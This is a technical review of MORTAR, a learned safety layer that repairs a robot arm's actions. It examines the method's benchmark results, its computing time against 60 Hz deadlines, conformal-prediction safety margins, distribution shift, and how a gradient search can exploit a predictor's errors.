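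The layer enforces its limit at every step, but in point reaching, cube stacking and ball catching, the arm needs to meet the distance limit only once and normally starts the run outside it. If the finger is 60 cm from its target and the limit is 24 cm, the finger would have to move 36 cm in a single step to satisfy the layer. At 60 steps per second, that is about 22 metres per second, far faster than the arm can move. The layer would then replace almost every action with an extreme one.

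Wang and colleagues refer readers to the original paper for details of the safety layer and don't specify which quantity they limited in each task, so it is unclear whether this happened. The TRPO point-reaching results suggest that something interfered with the arm near its target. With the safety layer, the arm always came within 24 cm of the target, but it came within 6 cm in only 21% of runs, compared with 71% without the layer.

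In ball balancing, the layer changed success by one point or less in all four comparisons, even though this task suits it better because the task's rule applies continuously. Looking only one step ahead is a handicap here too, because the motors tilt the tray and the tilt then accelerates the ball, so an action hardly changes the ball's position within one 17-millisecond step.

A fair test would use rules that apply at every step and would start correcting before the ball reached the real limit, as Dalal and colleagues did. The tester would train the linear model on data with a new random action at every step, and report how accurately it predicted the next measurement. Both layers should also have the same cap on correction size. MORTAR's search has a cap but the older layer's formula does not, so the older layer's losses could come from the size of its corrections as much as from their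 direction.

Another useful comparison would be between MORTAR's repairs and random changes of the same size, made at the same moments. If the random changes worked as well, the gains would not be due to the predictor's gradient.

Comparing MORTAR with a newer method would also be more informative. The Unrolling Safety Layer, published two years before MORTAR, far outperformed the 2018 layer on a simulated Franka-type arm. Its controller was trained together with the layer, but the layer's correction step could run on an already trained controller, as MORTAR does.

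### Success is not the same as avoiding damage

The experiments provide no direct evidence that MORTAR prevents collisions or damage, because none of their task-completion rules limits the arm's speed, force or contact with people and objects. Under the ball-catching rule as written, a ball that comes within 10 cm of the tool and then bounces away counts as a success. An arm that reaches its target point and then hits the table also counts as a success.

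The benchmark's dangerous behaviour rate, the share of time steps at which the arm is close to failing, can worsen while the success rate hardly changes. In the tests that *RQ2* describes, adding noise to the controllers' actions strongly affected this rate in cube stacking, although cube stacking was not among the tasks whose success rate dropped noticeably. A repair layer also alters actions, so it could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues report only success rates, though the same tests could have measured both.

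*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026) argues that completing a task is not enough if a robot damages itself or its surroundings. It introduces a benchmark that simulates damage, because existing simulators have no general way to detect or measure it. Repeating MORTAR's experiment with a rule about damage would test the method on the kind of harm most people mean by "unsafe".

### No replication and no test on a real arm

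As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of MORTAR, no later version of the study and no test of the method on a physical robot. The benchmark's code is public, with instructions for training and evaluating the controllers. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose some of MORTAR's settings themselves, including the factor that scales each repair.

It is uncertain how far the simulated results would carry over to a real arm. *RQ1* reports that half of the practitioners surveyed by the benchmark's developers thought Isaac Sim's physics was more accurate than that of other simulators, while the other half were neutral or disagreed. Some controllers trained on simulated assembly tasks have also worked on real robots, according to earlier work cited in *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a robot-learning framework built on the same simulator. For a repair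 layer to transfer, its predictor must also judge correctly which actions will fail on the real machine.

Of the recent physical experiments on related ideas, the closest in purpose is in *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), which tested a component that keeps a robot's planned movements executable after a disturbance. A two-armed robot wiped a vase while an operator pulled it sideways with a force of 50 newtons. The component raised the number of completed attempts from three to seven out of nine with three pulls per attempt, and from four to six out of nine with 30 pulls. It also made the robot's motion smoother. Nine attempts are very few, and a gap as wide as three to seven would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the component had no effect. The component also does a different job from a repair layer, which has to recognise that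 the controller's own choice is dangerous.

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) compares several ways to keep a ground robot safe over 20 trips. Unlike MORTAR's fixed controllers, the robot's controller keeps learning during operation, so an improvement could come from that learning as well as from the safety method.

In a third approach, the controller proposes several actions and a learned model chooses among them. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) warn in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that this can reduce performance when the model is overconfident. MORTAR uses a single predictor that doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so a test on a real arm would need to check for the same problem.

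## How much computing time does repair take, and what does more time buy?

In Wang and colleagues' tests, MORTAR added an average of 1.3 ms to each control step, bringing the total to 8.8 ms, well within the 16.67 ms available at 60 Hz. Two general-purpose search methods, allowed up to 100 iterations per repair, took longer than the control period on average, and neither matched MORTAR's overall success rate.

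### Why a late correction can do harm

During the control period, the time between one action and the next, the machine keeps moving while the computer calculates the next action. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out two problems with this delay in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*. The old action stays in force until the new one arrives, and by then the machine has left the state that the new one was calculated for.

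Suppose a ball must stay within 0.25 m of the centre of a tray, and it is at 0.22 m, rolling outward at 1 m/s. If the computer needs 28 ms to find a correction, the ball will have reached 0.248 m by the time the motors receive it. A gentle tilt that would have worked at 0.22 m is now too weak. If the ball had turned back in the meantime, the same tilt might have been too strong.

Ogri and colleagues simulated a spacecraft approaching a target, with a safety filter whose corrections took effect 0.05 seconds after each measurement. A filter designed as if there were no delay temporarily violated its safety condition, although the spacecraft stayed inside the safe region. A filter with an extra margin for the delay never violated the condition.

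The consequences of a missed deadline also depend on the machine. The physical version of the arm that Wang and colleagues simulated must receive a command every millisecond, according to Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements*. If a command is late, the arm discards it and either continues with the same acceleration or reuses the last motor torques, depending on the type of command. After about 20 late commands in a row, it stops. A repair layer that needs several milliseconds would therefore have to run outside the one-millisecond control loop, while a faster program sent the arm its commands. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends this kind of separation for learned controllers. It also warns that repeating the last action indefinitely can be especially dangerous if the action sets a speed or a torque.

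Some machines can tolerate an occasional late command. Engineers call a system "weakly hard" if it can miss a limited number of deadlines within a given window (*REPOSE*, 2026). A machine close to its safety limit can probably tolerate fewer late commands, and that is when a repair layer is most likely to be active.

### What a repair costs

Checking the proposed action takes one forward pass through the predictor at every step. Each repair move adds a backward pass to compute the gradient and a forward pass to score the new action.

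Suppose that every pass takes the same time, $p$. A step without repair then costs one extra pass, and a repair with $k$ moves costs $1 + 2k$ passes, so MORTAR's maximum of three moves costs seven. If the layer repairs a share $r$ of all steps, with $\bar k$ moves on average, the average time it adds per step is

$$p\,(1 + 2r\bar k).$$

Wang and colleagues timed the PPO controllers on a computer with an Intel i7-11800H processor and an NVIDIA 3080 graphics processor. MORTAR increased the average step time from 7.5 ms to 8.8 ms. The added time ranged from 0.5 ms in ball catching to 1.9 ms in peg insertion, where the average step took 10.5 ms.

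Repair was therefore a small part of the total. The 7.5 ms probably covers more than the controller's arithmetic, since small networks can run much faster. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), for example, a neural controller for a drone took 0.093 ms on the drone's flight-control chip.

Very different repair times can produce the same average. For peg insertion, the table shows how long a full three-move repair would take if different shares of steps needed repair. The estimates are based on an average of two moves per repair and exclude fixed overhead such as moving data.

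| Share of steps repaired | Time per pass | Step with a three-move repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.83 ms | 21.4 ms |
| 10% | 1.36 ms | 18.1 ms |
| 50% | 0.63 ms | 13.0 ms |
| 100% | 0.38 ms | 11.3 ms |

Every row gives an average of 10.5 ms, but in the first two rows a full repair would miss the 16.67 ms deadline.

The ball-catching result makes those two rows unlikely. MORTAR added only 0.5 ms there, including the check at every step, so a single pass took at most 0.5 ms on average. If a pass took no longer in the peg task, a full repair added at most 3.5 ms, for a total of about 12 ms.

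Passes this short make the deadline easier to meet. But if the 1.9 ms average covers all steps, the layer must have repaired about half of them or more, even though the controller fails in only 18% of runs. The average may instead cover only steps with a repair. Wang and colleagues write that they recorded the time "when MORTAR is activated", which could mean either. They don't report the number of repairs or the longest step time, which would settle the question.

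### What a hundred iterations bought

Wang and colleagues compared BIM, MORTAR's gradient search, with two older methods, Nelder-Mead and COBYLA, which use the predictor's scores but not its gradient. Nelder-Mead keeps a set of trial actions and repeatedly tries to replace the worst one. COBYLA fits a linear approximation to the scores of several trial actions and uses it to choose the next. For an arm with seven joints, both methods need eight trial actions before they can begin searching, whereas a single gradient shows how to adjust all seven joints.

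The table gives success rates for the cases in which the methods differed most. The last two rows give the average success rate over all 16 combinations of task, controller and rule, and the average time per step with the PPO controllers. (For TRPO ball balancing under the standard rule, the average uses MORTAR's 100% figure instead of the conflicting 93%.)

| Case | No repair | MORTAR | Nelder-Mead, 3 | Nelder-Mead, 100 | COBYLA, 3 | COBYLA, 100 |
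|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO peg in hole, standard | 82% | 86% | 74% | 68% | 78% | 75% |
| TRPO peg in hole, standard | 92% | 98% | 91% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| PPO point reaching, strict | 66% | 69% | 68% | 75% | 66% | 60% |
| PPO cube stacking, strict | 86% | 92% | 87% | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| TRPO cube stacking, strict | 80% | 83% | 85% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| **Average of all 16 cases** | **86.9%** | **89.2%** | **86.8%** | **87.7%** | **86.8%** | **86.7%** |
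| **Average time per step** | **7.5 ms** | **8.8 ms** | **10.9 ms** | **28.1 ms** | **8.8 ms** | **18.2 ms** |

With three iterations, COBYLA was as fast as MORTAR but less successful. Wang and colleagues write that BIM outperformed both methods in 15 of the 16 cases at this setting, but six of those were ties for first place, mostly on tasks where almost every run succeeded anyway.

Going from three to 100 iterations raised Nelder-Mead's success rate in seven cases, lowered it in three and left six unchanged. For COBYLA, the rate rose in six cases and fell in five. On strict cube stacking with TRPO, 100 Nelder-Mead iterations reached 90%, compared with 83% for MORTAR. On peg insertion with PPO, 100 Nelder-Mead iterations reduced success to 68%, below the 82% the controller achieved without repair.

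Many of these differences could be chance. If each rate came from 100 episodes, the difference between two of the 16-case averages would have a standard error of about one percentage point. Every solver's average is within that distance of the unrepaired controllers' average. The 14-point drop on peg insertion is less likely to be chance, because it is more than twice its standard error.

In MORTAR's published algorithm, the simulation advances only after the layer has chosen an action, so lateness can't explain that drop. The extra iterations found actions that did worse in the task, which can happen because the search follows an imperfect predictor. Because the simulation waits for the search, the successes of the slow methods are also optimistic. With 100 iterations, Nelder-Mead averaged between 20.0 and 33.5 ms on the five tasks, so its corrections would usually arrive late on a real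 arm at 60 Hz. COBYLA's averages ranged from 9.5 ms on ball catching to 22.7 ms on cube stacking.

The comparison doesn't show whether more BIM moves would help, because Wang and colleagues tested BIM only with a maximum of three. This cap also limits how far BIM can change an action, so the other methods may have made larger changes as well as searching for longer.

### Spending time to stay close to the controller

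A repair layer can also use extra time to find a safe action that interferes less with the task. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) compares two ways of replacing an unsafe action in simulated robot-arm tasks. The faster method uses the action proposed by a second network trained only for safety. The slower method scores up to 200 candidate actions and chooses the acceptable one closest to the controller's proposal.

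The quick method took about 43 ms per step and the slow one about 220 ms, against a control period of 50 ms. In a block-stacking task with camera images, the slow method completed 52% of runs, compared with 33% for the quick one, but it followed the safety instruction to pick up the blocks in the right order less often, in 80% of runs compared with 86%. As in MORTAR's tests, the simulator waited for the layer, so a real robot could not have used the slow method with a 50 ms control period.

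Searching was slow here mainly because there were many candidates to evaluate. The critic that evaluated each action took less than 0.5 ms per run, similar to the estimate for MORTAR's predictor. Most of the quick method's 43 ms was spent running the large network that interprets the images. MORTAR avoids this step because its input is a short list of measurements.

### Why an average is not enough

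Some steps could take longer than 16.67 ms even though the average is 8.8 ms. In the simple budget that *Physical AI* gives for a control loop, the longest computation, the longest interruption by other programs and the largest variation in starting time must add up to less than the deadline. The longest time measured in a test is not a guaranteed maximum, because a longer test might include a slower step.

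Rare delays can be far longer than the average run time. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, timed 50,000 runs of each of five image-recognition networks on a workstation's graphics processor while other programs kept the computer busy. One network had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took 97.99 ms longer than its fastest, or almost six control periods at 60 Hz. At that rate, a delay that happens once in 50,000 steps would happen about four times an hour.

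The delay came from the main processor, which has to start each computation on the graphics processor. Sinha and colleagues had reserved a processor core for this, but the core's requests still passed through parts of the operating system that other programs were using. When they moved the whole loop onto the graphics processor, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs fell to 0.009–0.086 ms, depending on the network.

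A busy main processor slows networks that run on it much more than networks that run on a graphics processor. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a network on the main processor slowed from 14.5 to 73.7 ms when other work took up 75% of that processor, while a version on the graphics processor stayed at about 10.6 ms. A repair layer that meets its deadline on an idle test computer may therefore miss it on a robot that is also processing video and recording data.

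The slowest steps are those with a repair, and they occur when the predictor expects a failure. Average computing time can therefore stay low over many uneventful steps even if the few steps that matter most finish late.

### How design choices affect the time

The timing model shows which design choices change the average computing time per step and which change the longest. The next table assumes that the controller takes 7.5 ms and each pass takes 0.4 ms. In the basic design, the layer repairs 10% of steps, using two moves per repair on average and three at most. The other rows each change only the setting they name.

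| Design | Average step | Longest step |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 8.1 ms | 10.3 ms |
| Higher threshold, 50% of steps repaired | 8.7 ms | 10.3 ms |
| No early stop, always three moves | 8.1 ms | 10.3 ms |
| Predictor twice as slow | 8.6 ms | 13.1 ms |
| No early stop, always 20 moves | 9.5 ms | 23.9 ms |

(The longest step here leaves out delays from other programs.)

The threshold and the early stop affect the average computing time but not the maximum. A designer can therefore choose the threshold for its effect on safety and false alarms, as long as a full repair fits into the control period. The early stop saves little time when repairs are rare and short, but it still keeps changes to the action small.

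The maximum number of moves matters far more for the deadline. With 20 moves, the average step would still take only 9.5 ms, but every repair would miss the deadline. Ten moves would take 15.9 ms, leaving less than a millisecond for reading sensors and sending commands.

Computing time breaks down similarly in other gradient-based layers. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a driving controller with five correction steps took less than 4 ms, and one with 15 took less than 10 ms. Each step computes two gradients, one for reward and one for safety cost, and these corrections account for more than 90% of the computing time. The Unrolling Safety Layer's 20 steps added only about 2 ms on a desktop computer, so the number of steps that fit in a given time depends heavily on the network and the code.

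Timing only the gradient computation can underestimate the time that repair adds. *G2MAF* (2026) uses a single gradient step to improve the decisions of several cooperating agents. Computing the gradient took 3.85 ms on average, but the time for a complete decision rose by 9.25 ms, from 157.86 to 167.11 ms.

A larger predictor slows down every step, including those without a repair. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) compared filters that used different networks to process camera images. The fastest took 8.9 ms. The slowest took 19.3 ms, which is short enough to run at 50 Hz but not at 60 Hz. The study also found that a network good at recognising failures does not necessarily make a good safety filter, so the extra time may not improve the corrections.

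Closed-form corrections, such as those of Dalal and colleagues, don't iterate and take almost the same time whenever they are needed. An exact method can also have a fixed limit on its number of steps. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) presents one for problems with a single linear safety constraint and separate limits on each component of the action. It needs at most two steps per component, or 14 for a seven-joint arm. General-purpose solvers usually continue until the remaining error is small enough, so a designer can't be sure in advance how many steps the solver will take.

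A system can also compute a new correction only when the old one is about to become unsuitable. In Ogri and colleagues' spacecraft simulation, this reduced the number of computations from 2,401 to 142, and the safety condition still held. This frees the computer for other work but does not make each computation faster. The method also relies on known limits on how quickly the safety margin can shrink, which MORTAR's predictor does not provide.

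### Timings on robots' own computers

Wang and colleagues did not time MORTAR on the kind of small computer that a mobile robot carries. The best recent comparison is for a different safety calculation, which finds the states from which a machine can still avoid danger. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026), this calculation took 2.4 to 3.5 times as long on a Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, as on a desktop graphics card. If MORTAR slowed down by the same factor, the average step would take 21 to 31 ms. The controller alone would take 18 to 26 ms, so it would miss the 60 Hz deadline even without repair.

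Safety layers for larger systems often have little time to spare. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports that a safety shield took 14 ms on an older computer, the Jetson AGX Orin. The robot's full decision process took a median of 590 ms, and 1% of decisions took longer than 870 ms. The shield therefore runs without waiting for the rest of the process. Moving the decisions to a faster computer over a local network cut the median to 165 ms, but 0.4% of decisions timed out and the robot had to fall back on its own computer.

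In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a layer that keeps a robot arm away from obstacles took an average of 49 ms out of a 50 ms period. The correction took 11 ms, and finding the obstacles in camera images took most of the rest. With an average so close to the limit, some steps probably exceeded it.

Layers can run much faster on machines with simpler measurements and well-understood physics. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a safety filter on an electric motor drive with a worst-case computing time of 0.028 ms, within a period of 0.15 ms.

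Careful programming can also make a neural network much faster. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) describes a controller for a magnetically levitated platform. The controller runs every 0.25 ms and stops with a fault if a single cycle takes longer. Its developers rewrote the network to use the processor's vector instructions, which carry out several calculations at once, and approximated some of its functions. The rewritten network ran eight times as fast as a straightforward version.

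## Why can a repaired action still be unsafe?

A repaired action can be unsafe even if it reaches the motors in time. MORTAR checks the repaired action with the same predictor that flagged the original, so one error in the predictor can make both decisions wrong. Even a perfect predictor cannot help if no available action can keep the machine safe, or if the sensor readings are wrong.

### Violations the predictor misses

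If the predictor overestimates the score of an unsafe action, the action goes through unchanged. Wang and colleagues call reducing these misses a crucial direction for future work. Their predictors got the sign of the score wrong in 6% to 17% of test cases, but the paper doesn't report misses separately from false alarms.

The repair layer checks the next action 17 ms later, but the state has hardly changed by then. If the predictor is wrong about a particular kind of state, it is therefore about as likely to miss ten unsafe actions in a row as to miss one. If it missed 10% of unsafe actions independently at each step, it would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion times.

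Part of the problem is that MORTAR's predictor learns an average. Cairoli and colleagues train networks to predict quantiles of the score instead. For the 5% quantile, the value that only 5% of outcomes fall below, they use a lopsided training penalty:

$$L(y, \hat y) = 0.05\,\max(y - \hat y, 0) + 0.95\,\max(\hat y - y, 0),$$

where $y$ is the true score and $\hat y$ the prediction. Predicting 0.1 too high costs 0.095, while predicting 0.1 too low costs only 0.005, which pushes the network towards caution. The earlier example of an action that scores +0.15 in 90% of runs and −0.20 in the rest passed a threshold of 0 on its average, but its 5% quantile is −0.20 and fails.

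They predict a low and a high quantile for each state. If both are above zero, the system will probably satisfy its rule. If zero lies between them, the outcome is uncertain. But the network can get a quantile wrong, so they correct the interval with conformal prediction, a statistical method.

### A safety margin from held-out runs

Conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors on new data and turns them into a margin. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method works with any predictor and does not assume a particular shape for the error distribution.

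Suppose that a designer sets aside nine runs that played no part in training. At the same moment in each run, the designer records the predicted score and later subtracts the actual one. A positive error means that the predictor was too optimistic. In order, the errors are

−0.12, −0.07, −0.03, 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.19 m.

The designer then chooses how often the margin may fail, say $\delta = 20\%$. With $K$ calibration runs, the margin $C$ is the error at position

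$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8,$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. The eighth error is 0.11 m. A predicted score of +0.15 now gives a lower bound of +0.04, which passes. A prediction of +0.06 gives −0.05, which fails. The effect is the same as raising the threshold from 0 to 0.11.

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{actual score} \ge \text{predicted score} - C) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

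If the new run comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The formal condition, called exchangeability, is that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability.

A stricter margin needs more data. The smallest usable number of runs is 9 for $\delta = 10\%$, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, the position given by the formula is past the end of the list of errors, so the margin becomes infinite.

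For a reliable controller, $\delta$ must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. The PPO ball-balancing controller fails in 2% of runs, so a guarantee with $\delta = 5\%$ could hold even if the predictor missed every failure. At $\delta = 0.1\%$, the predictor could miss at most a twentieth of the failures. The guarantee is also an average over all runs, so the errors it allows may cluster in the most dangerous states.

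A repair layer also makes 300 predictions per run, and those predictions are not independent. The designer can take the largest overestimate in each calibration run as that run's single error, so that the margin covers the whole run. Splitting the allowance evenly over the 300 steps would also work, but for $\delta = 10\%$ it would require at least 2,999 calibration runs instead of 9.

The resulting margin may be too large to use. No ball-balancing run can score above 0.25 m under the standard rule, so with a margin of 0.30 m even a perfectly balanced ball would trigger a repair if the predictor scored it correctly.

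### When new runs differ from the old ones

The counting argument fails if new runs come from a different source, a problem known as distribution shift. A heavier tray, a worn joint, or a move from a simulator to a real arm could cause it.

MORTAR's design also causes a shift, because its predictor is trained on data from the controller with random noise but evaluates the controller with repairs. Independent random pushes mostly cancel out, so 25 pushes of 0.1 typically add up to about 0.5. Twenty-five repairs of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 2.5, which could take the arm into states that the recordings do not contain.

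Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, enlarge the margin to allow for a limited shift. One way to measure the shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is at most $\epsilon = 0.1$, something that happened in 5% of the old runs could happen in up to 15% of the new ones. For this measure, their adjustment simplifies to

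$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil.$$

In the nine-run example, a shift of 0.1 raises the position from eight to nine and the margin from 0.11 to 0.19 m. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $\delta$, the margin is infinite no matter how many runs the designer records. A designer who wants the bound to fail in at most 2% of runs can therefore tolerate only shifts below 0.02.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above a minimum height. They raised the standard deviation of the height noise from 3 to 3.5 feet, which gave an estimated shift of 0.142. When they applied the margin directly to the STL score, only the version adjusted for the shift reached the target of 80% correct bounds.

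The second test used a Franka arm in Isaac Sim, as MORTAR's experiments did. The arm had to carry a box past a human inspector, moving slowly while near the person. The shift moved the box's starting position by 1 cm along each of two axes. Nearly 10% of the new starting positions lay outside the original area, yet the estimated shift in the score errors was only 0.051. The method monitored the arm without changing its actions.

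To estimate these shifts, they compared hundreds of runs from the old and new conditions. A designer with that many runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly. Without them, the designer has to guess how large the shift is. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, acknowledge that the limit on the shift is often unknown in practice and acts as a tuning parameter. If the actual shift exceeds the chosen limit, the guarantee may not hold.

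Another approach is to keep measuring the errors during operation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter built on a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change. At each step, the filter compares the predicted state with the one it infers from the latest observation. It uses recent errors to set a range of plausible states and judges safety by the worst state in that range. MORTAR cannot adapt this quickly, because a run's true score is known only when the run ends.

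### Why searching for a good score breaks the guarantee

The margin from conformal prediction covers actions chosen in the same way as those in the calibration runs. A repair layer chooses actions because the predictor scores them highly, and this favours actions whose scores are too high.

Return to the margin of 0.11 m, which the predictor's error exceeds 20% of the time. Suppose that the search compares three actions that are in fact equally safe, and that the predictor's errors on them are independent. The action with the highest predicted score is then the one with the largest overestimate. The chance that its error exceeds the margin is

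$$1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%.$$

With ten actions the chance is 89%. Real errors on similar actions are not independent, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still grows as the search gets longer. This may be one reason why 100 iterations of Nelder-Mead did worse than no repair on peg insertion.

MORTAR's gradient search compares few actions, but it can step in the wrong direction. The gradient of the predicted score is the true gradient plus the gradient of the error, and a small error can have a steep gradient. For example, a ripple in the predicted score with an amplitude of 0.01 that repeats every 0.1 units of action has a slope of up to 0.63. If the true slope is 0.3, this ripple can reverse the direction of a step, even though it would barely change test accuracy.

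Recalibrating the margin with repairs switched on is circular, because the new margin changes which actions the layer repairs, and those repairs change the runs that the margin came from. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) illustrates this with a robot near a pedestrian. A larger safety distance changes the robot's path, and the pedestrian responds differently, so the old calibration data no longer apply.

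*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous shift, since it comes from the system's own controller, and looks for a margin that remains valid after the system has adapted to it. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one iterative method guarantees that the process settles under certain conditions, but not that the margin is valid after each update. Another method adjusts the margin online and guarantees only that it is valid on average over the long run. A layer could meet that guarantee even if its margin failed in the few dangerous moments, as long as it held during hours of easy operation.

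For a single arm, the designer can freeze the controller, the predictor and all repair settings, then record new runs with repairs switched on. Future runs of the frozen system under the same conditions are exchangeable with the recorded runs, so a margin calculated from the recorded runs is valid for the actions the arm actually carries out. If the designer uses that margin to change the threshold, they have to freeze the system and record new runs again.

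### What happens when a search exploits a predictor

The basic iterative method was originally a way to fool image classifiers, so it is well suited to finding a predictor's mistakes. Experiments from 2026 show how far a predicted score can be from the actual one, though none of them tested MORTAR.

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) searched for better robot designs instead of better actions. They trained a value function, a network that predicts how well a robot will perform, then froze it and followed its gradient for 50 steps. One version used a penalty to keep the search near an existing, well-engineered design. The table shows averages over three starting designs per robot.

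| Robot | Penalty for leaving the known design | Predicted value | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs) | Yes | 2.4 → 5.8 | 27.6 → 41.8 |
| Go2 | No | 2.4 → 6.2 | 27.6 → 8.7 |
| MIT Humanoid | Yes | 2.3 → 5.4 | 0.2 → 31.4 |
| MIT Humanoid | No | 2.3 → 5.6 | 0.2 → 2.4 |
| Golem (six legs) | Yes | 0.6 → 5.2 | 2.3 → 20.0 |
| Golem | No | 0.6 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 2.8 |

Without the penalty, the search found designs that had higher predicted values but made much worse robots. On random designs, the network's predictions fell along with the real return as the designs moved away from the known one, but the search had found unusual combinations on which the network was badly wrong. MORTAR's predictor tests measure accuracy only on randomly sampled data, which is weak evidence of accuracy on the actions a search will find.

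MORTAR is less likely to go wrong because it stops after three steps and a robot arm's action has only a handful of adjustable parameters, compared with between 358 and 688 in these designs. Even without the penalty, two of the three robots were better after ten steps than at the start.

*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant because it studies robot actions. Its controllers refine random noise into an action over several steps, using the gradient of a critic to shift each step towards a higher expected reward. One version computed the gradient at the unfinished, noisy actions, which the critic had not been trained on. This version's actions had higher predicted values than those of any other method compared, but it performed poorly on the simulated tasks. Its final actions were also the furthest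 from those in the training data.

Their own method first estimates the finished action and computes the gradient there. It did far better, so following a learned gradient can work if the network was trained on the kind of action it evaluates. It also beat taking gradient steps on a finished action, the closest of their comparisons to MORTAR. Performance got worse when the guidance was too strong and, on some tasks, when the critic was trained on less data.

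### Which remedies help

A common remedy, which Ju and colleagues also used, is to train several predictors and distrust actions on which they disagree. Suppose five predictors score an action at +0.10, +0.08, +0.05, −0.02 and −0.06. The average is +0.03, so the action passes, but a layer that uses the lowest score would reject the action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that intervenes if predicted safety is low or disagreement is high.

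Disagreement between the network's three outputs did give a warning in Bohlinger and Peters' tests. When they pushed the humanoid's design five times as far in the direction the search had found, its real return fell from 30.7 to 4.4, while the predicted value fell only from 5.41 to 5.03. The disagreement rose from almost zero to 0.16.

But predictors that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes. *When World Models Lie* reports cases in which disagreement stayed low although the predictions were consistently wrong. The critic in Zhou and colleagues' tests already took the lower of two estimates, and the search still exploited its errors. Five copies of MORTAR's predictor would all learn from the same shared run labels, so they might all make the errors those labels cause. A pessimistic layer would also raise more alarms, and most alarms may already be false when the controller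 is reliable.

If the designer can put a limit on the predictor's error, a fixed margin can absorb it. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) derives one for a learned safety function with an error of size $\varepsilon$. The system may then overshoot the intended safety boundary by up to

$$\frac{2\beta}{1-\beta}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant below 1 in the method. For $\beta = 0.9$, the overshoot can be 18 times the error, so the designer has to tighten the limits by a similar amount. An error of 1 cm would call for a margin of 18 cm, most of the 25 cm allowed in ball balancing.

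Staying close to known actions has the best experimental support here, but the choice of actions matters. In Bohlinger and Peters' tests, most of the benefit came from the known design. Moving straight towards it without using the value function improved the Go2's return by 19.6 points, compared with 20.6 for the full method. MORTAR stays close to the controller's proposed action, which the predictor has just rejected. Actions from successful runs in similar states would be a better reference, and the layer could reject any repair that is far from all of them.

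None of these remedies shows whether a particular repair worked. *FlowDPG* (2026) points out that a higher score from the critic that guided a search doesn't show whether the action improved or the search exploited an error in the critic. The study instead checks the gradient on actions the critic had no part in choosing, measuring whether those that happened to lie in the gradient's direction led to more progress on the task. MORTAR's noisy recordings would allow the same check without new runs. If the predictor's gradient is accurate, random noise that happened to point along it should be followed by better outcomes.

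### When no safe action remains

Consider a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, with no room to swerve. If the brakes can slow it by 8 m/s² on a dry road, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

to stop. At 30 m, full braking leaves 5 m to spare, which the car covers in a quarter of a second. At 20 m, no action avoids the crash. Full braking is still worthwhile, because it cuts the impact speed to about 9 m/s and removes 80% of the car's kinetic energy.

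A repair layer may be limited to much weaker braking than the brakes can provide. Suppose an action of −1 means full braking and the controller keeps proposing 0, which means coasting. MORTAR's three moves of 0.1 can then lower the action only to −0.3 at each step.

| Braking | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full, dry road | 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| Full, wet road | 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| Largest repair, dry road | 2.4 m/s² | 83 m |

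The cap that keeps the layer from exploiting its predictor also makes it too weak for an emergency. Distribution shift can also make a repair late. On the wet road, a predictor trained on dry roads might not raise an alarm until the car is 30 m away, which is 20 m too late.

Allowing more correction iterations only partly solves the problem. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that moving an unsafe action into the safe region can take hundreds of iterations. In one of the Unrolling Safety Layer's tests, correction alone left violations in 38.87% of steps.

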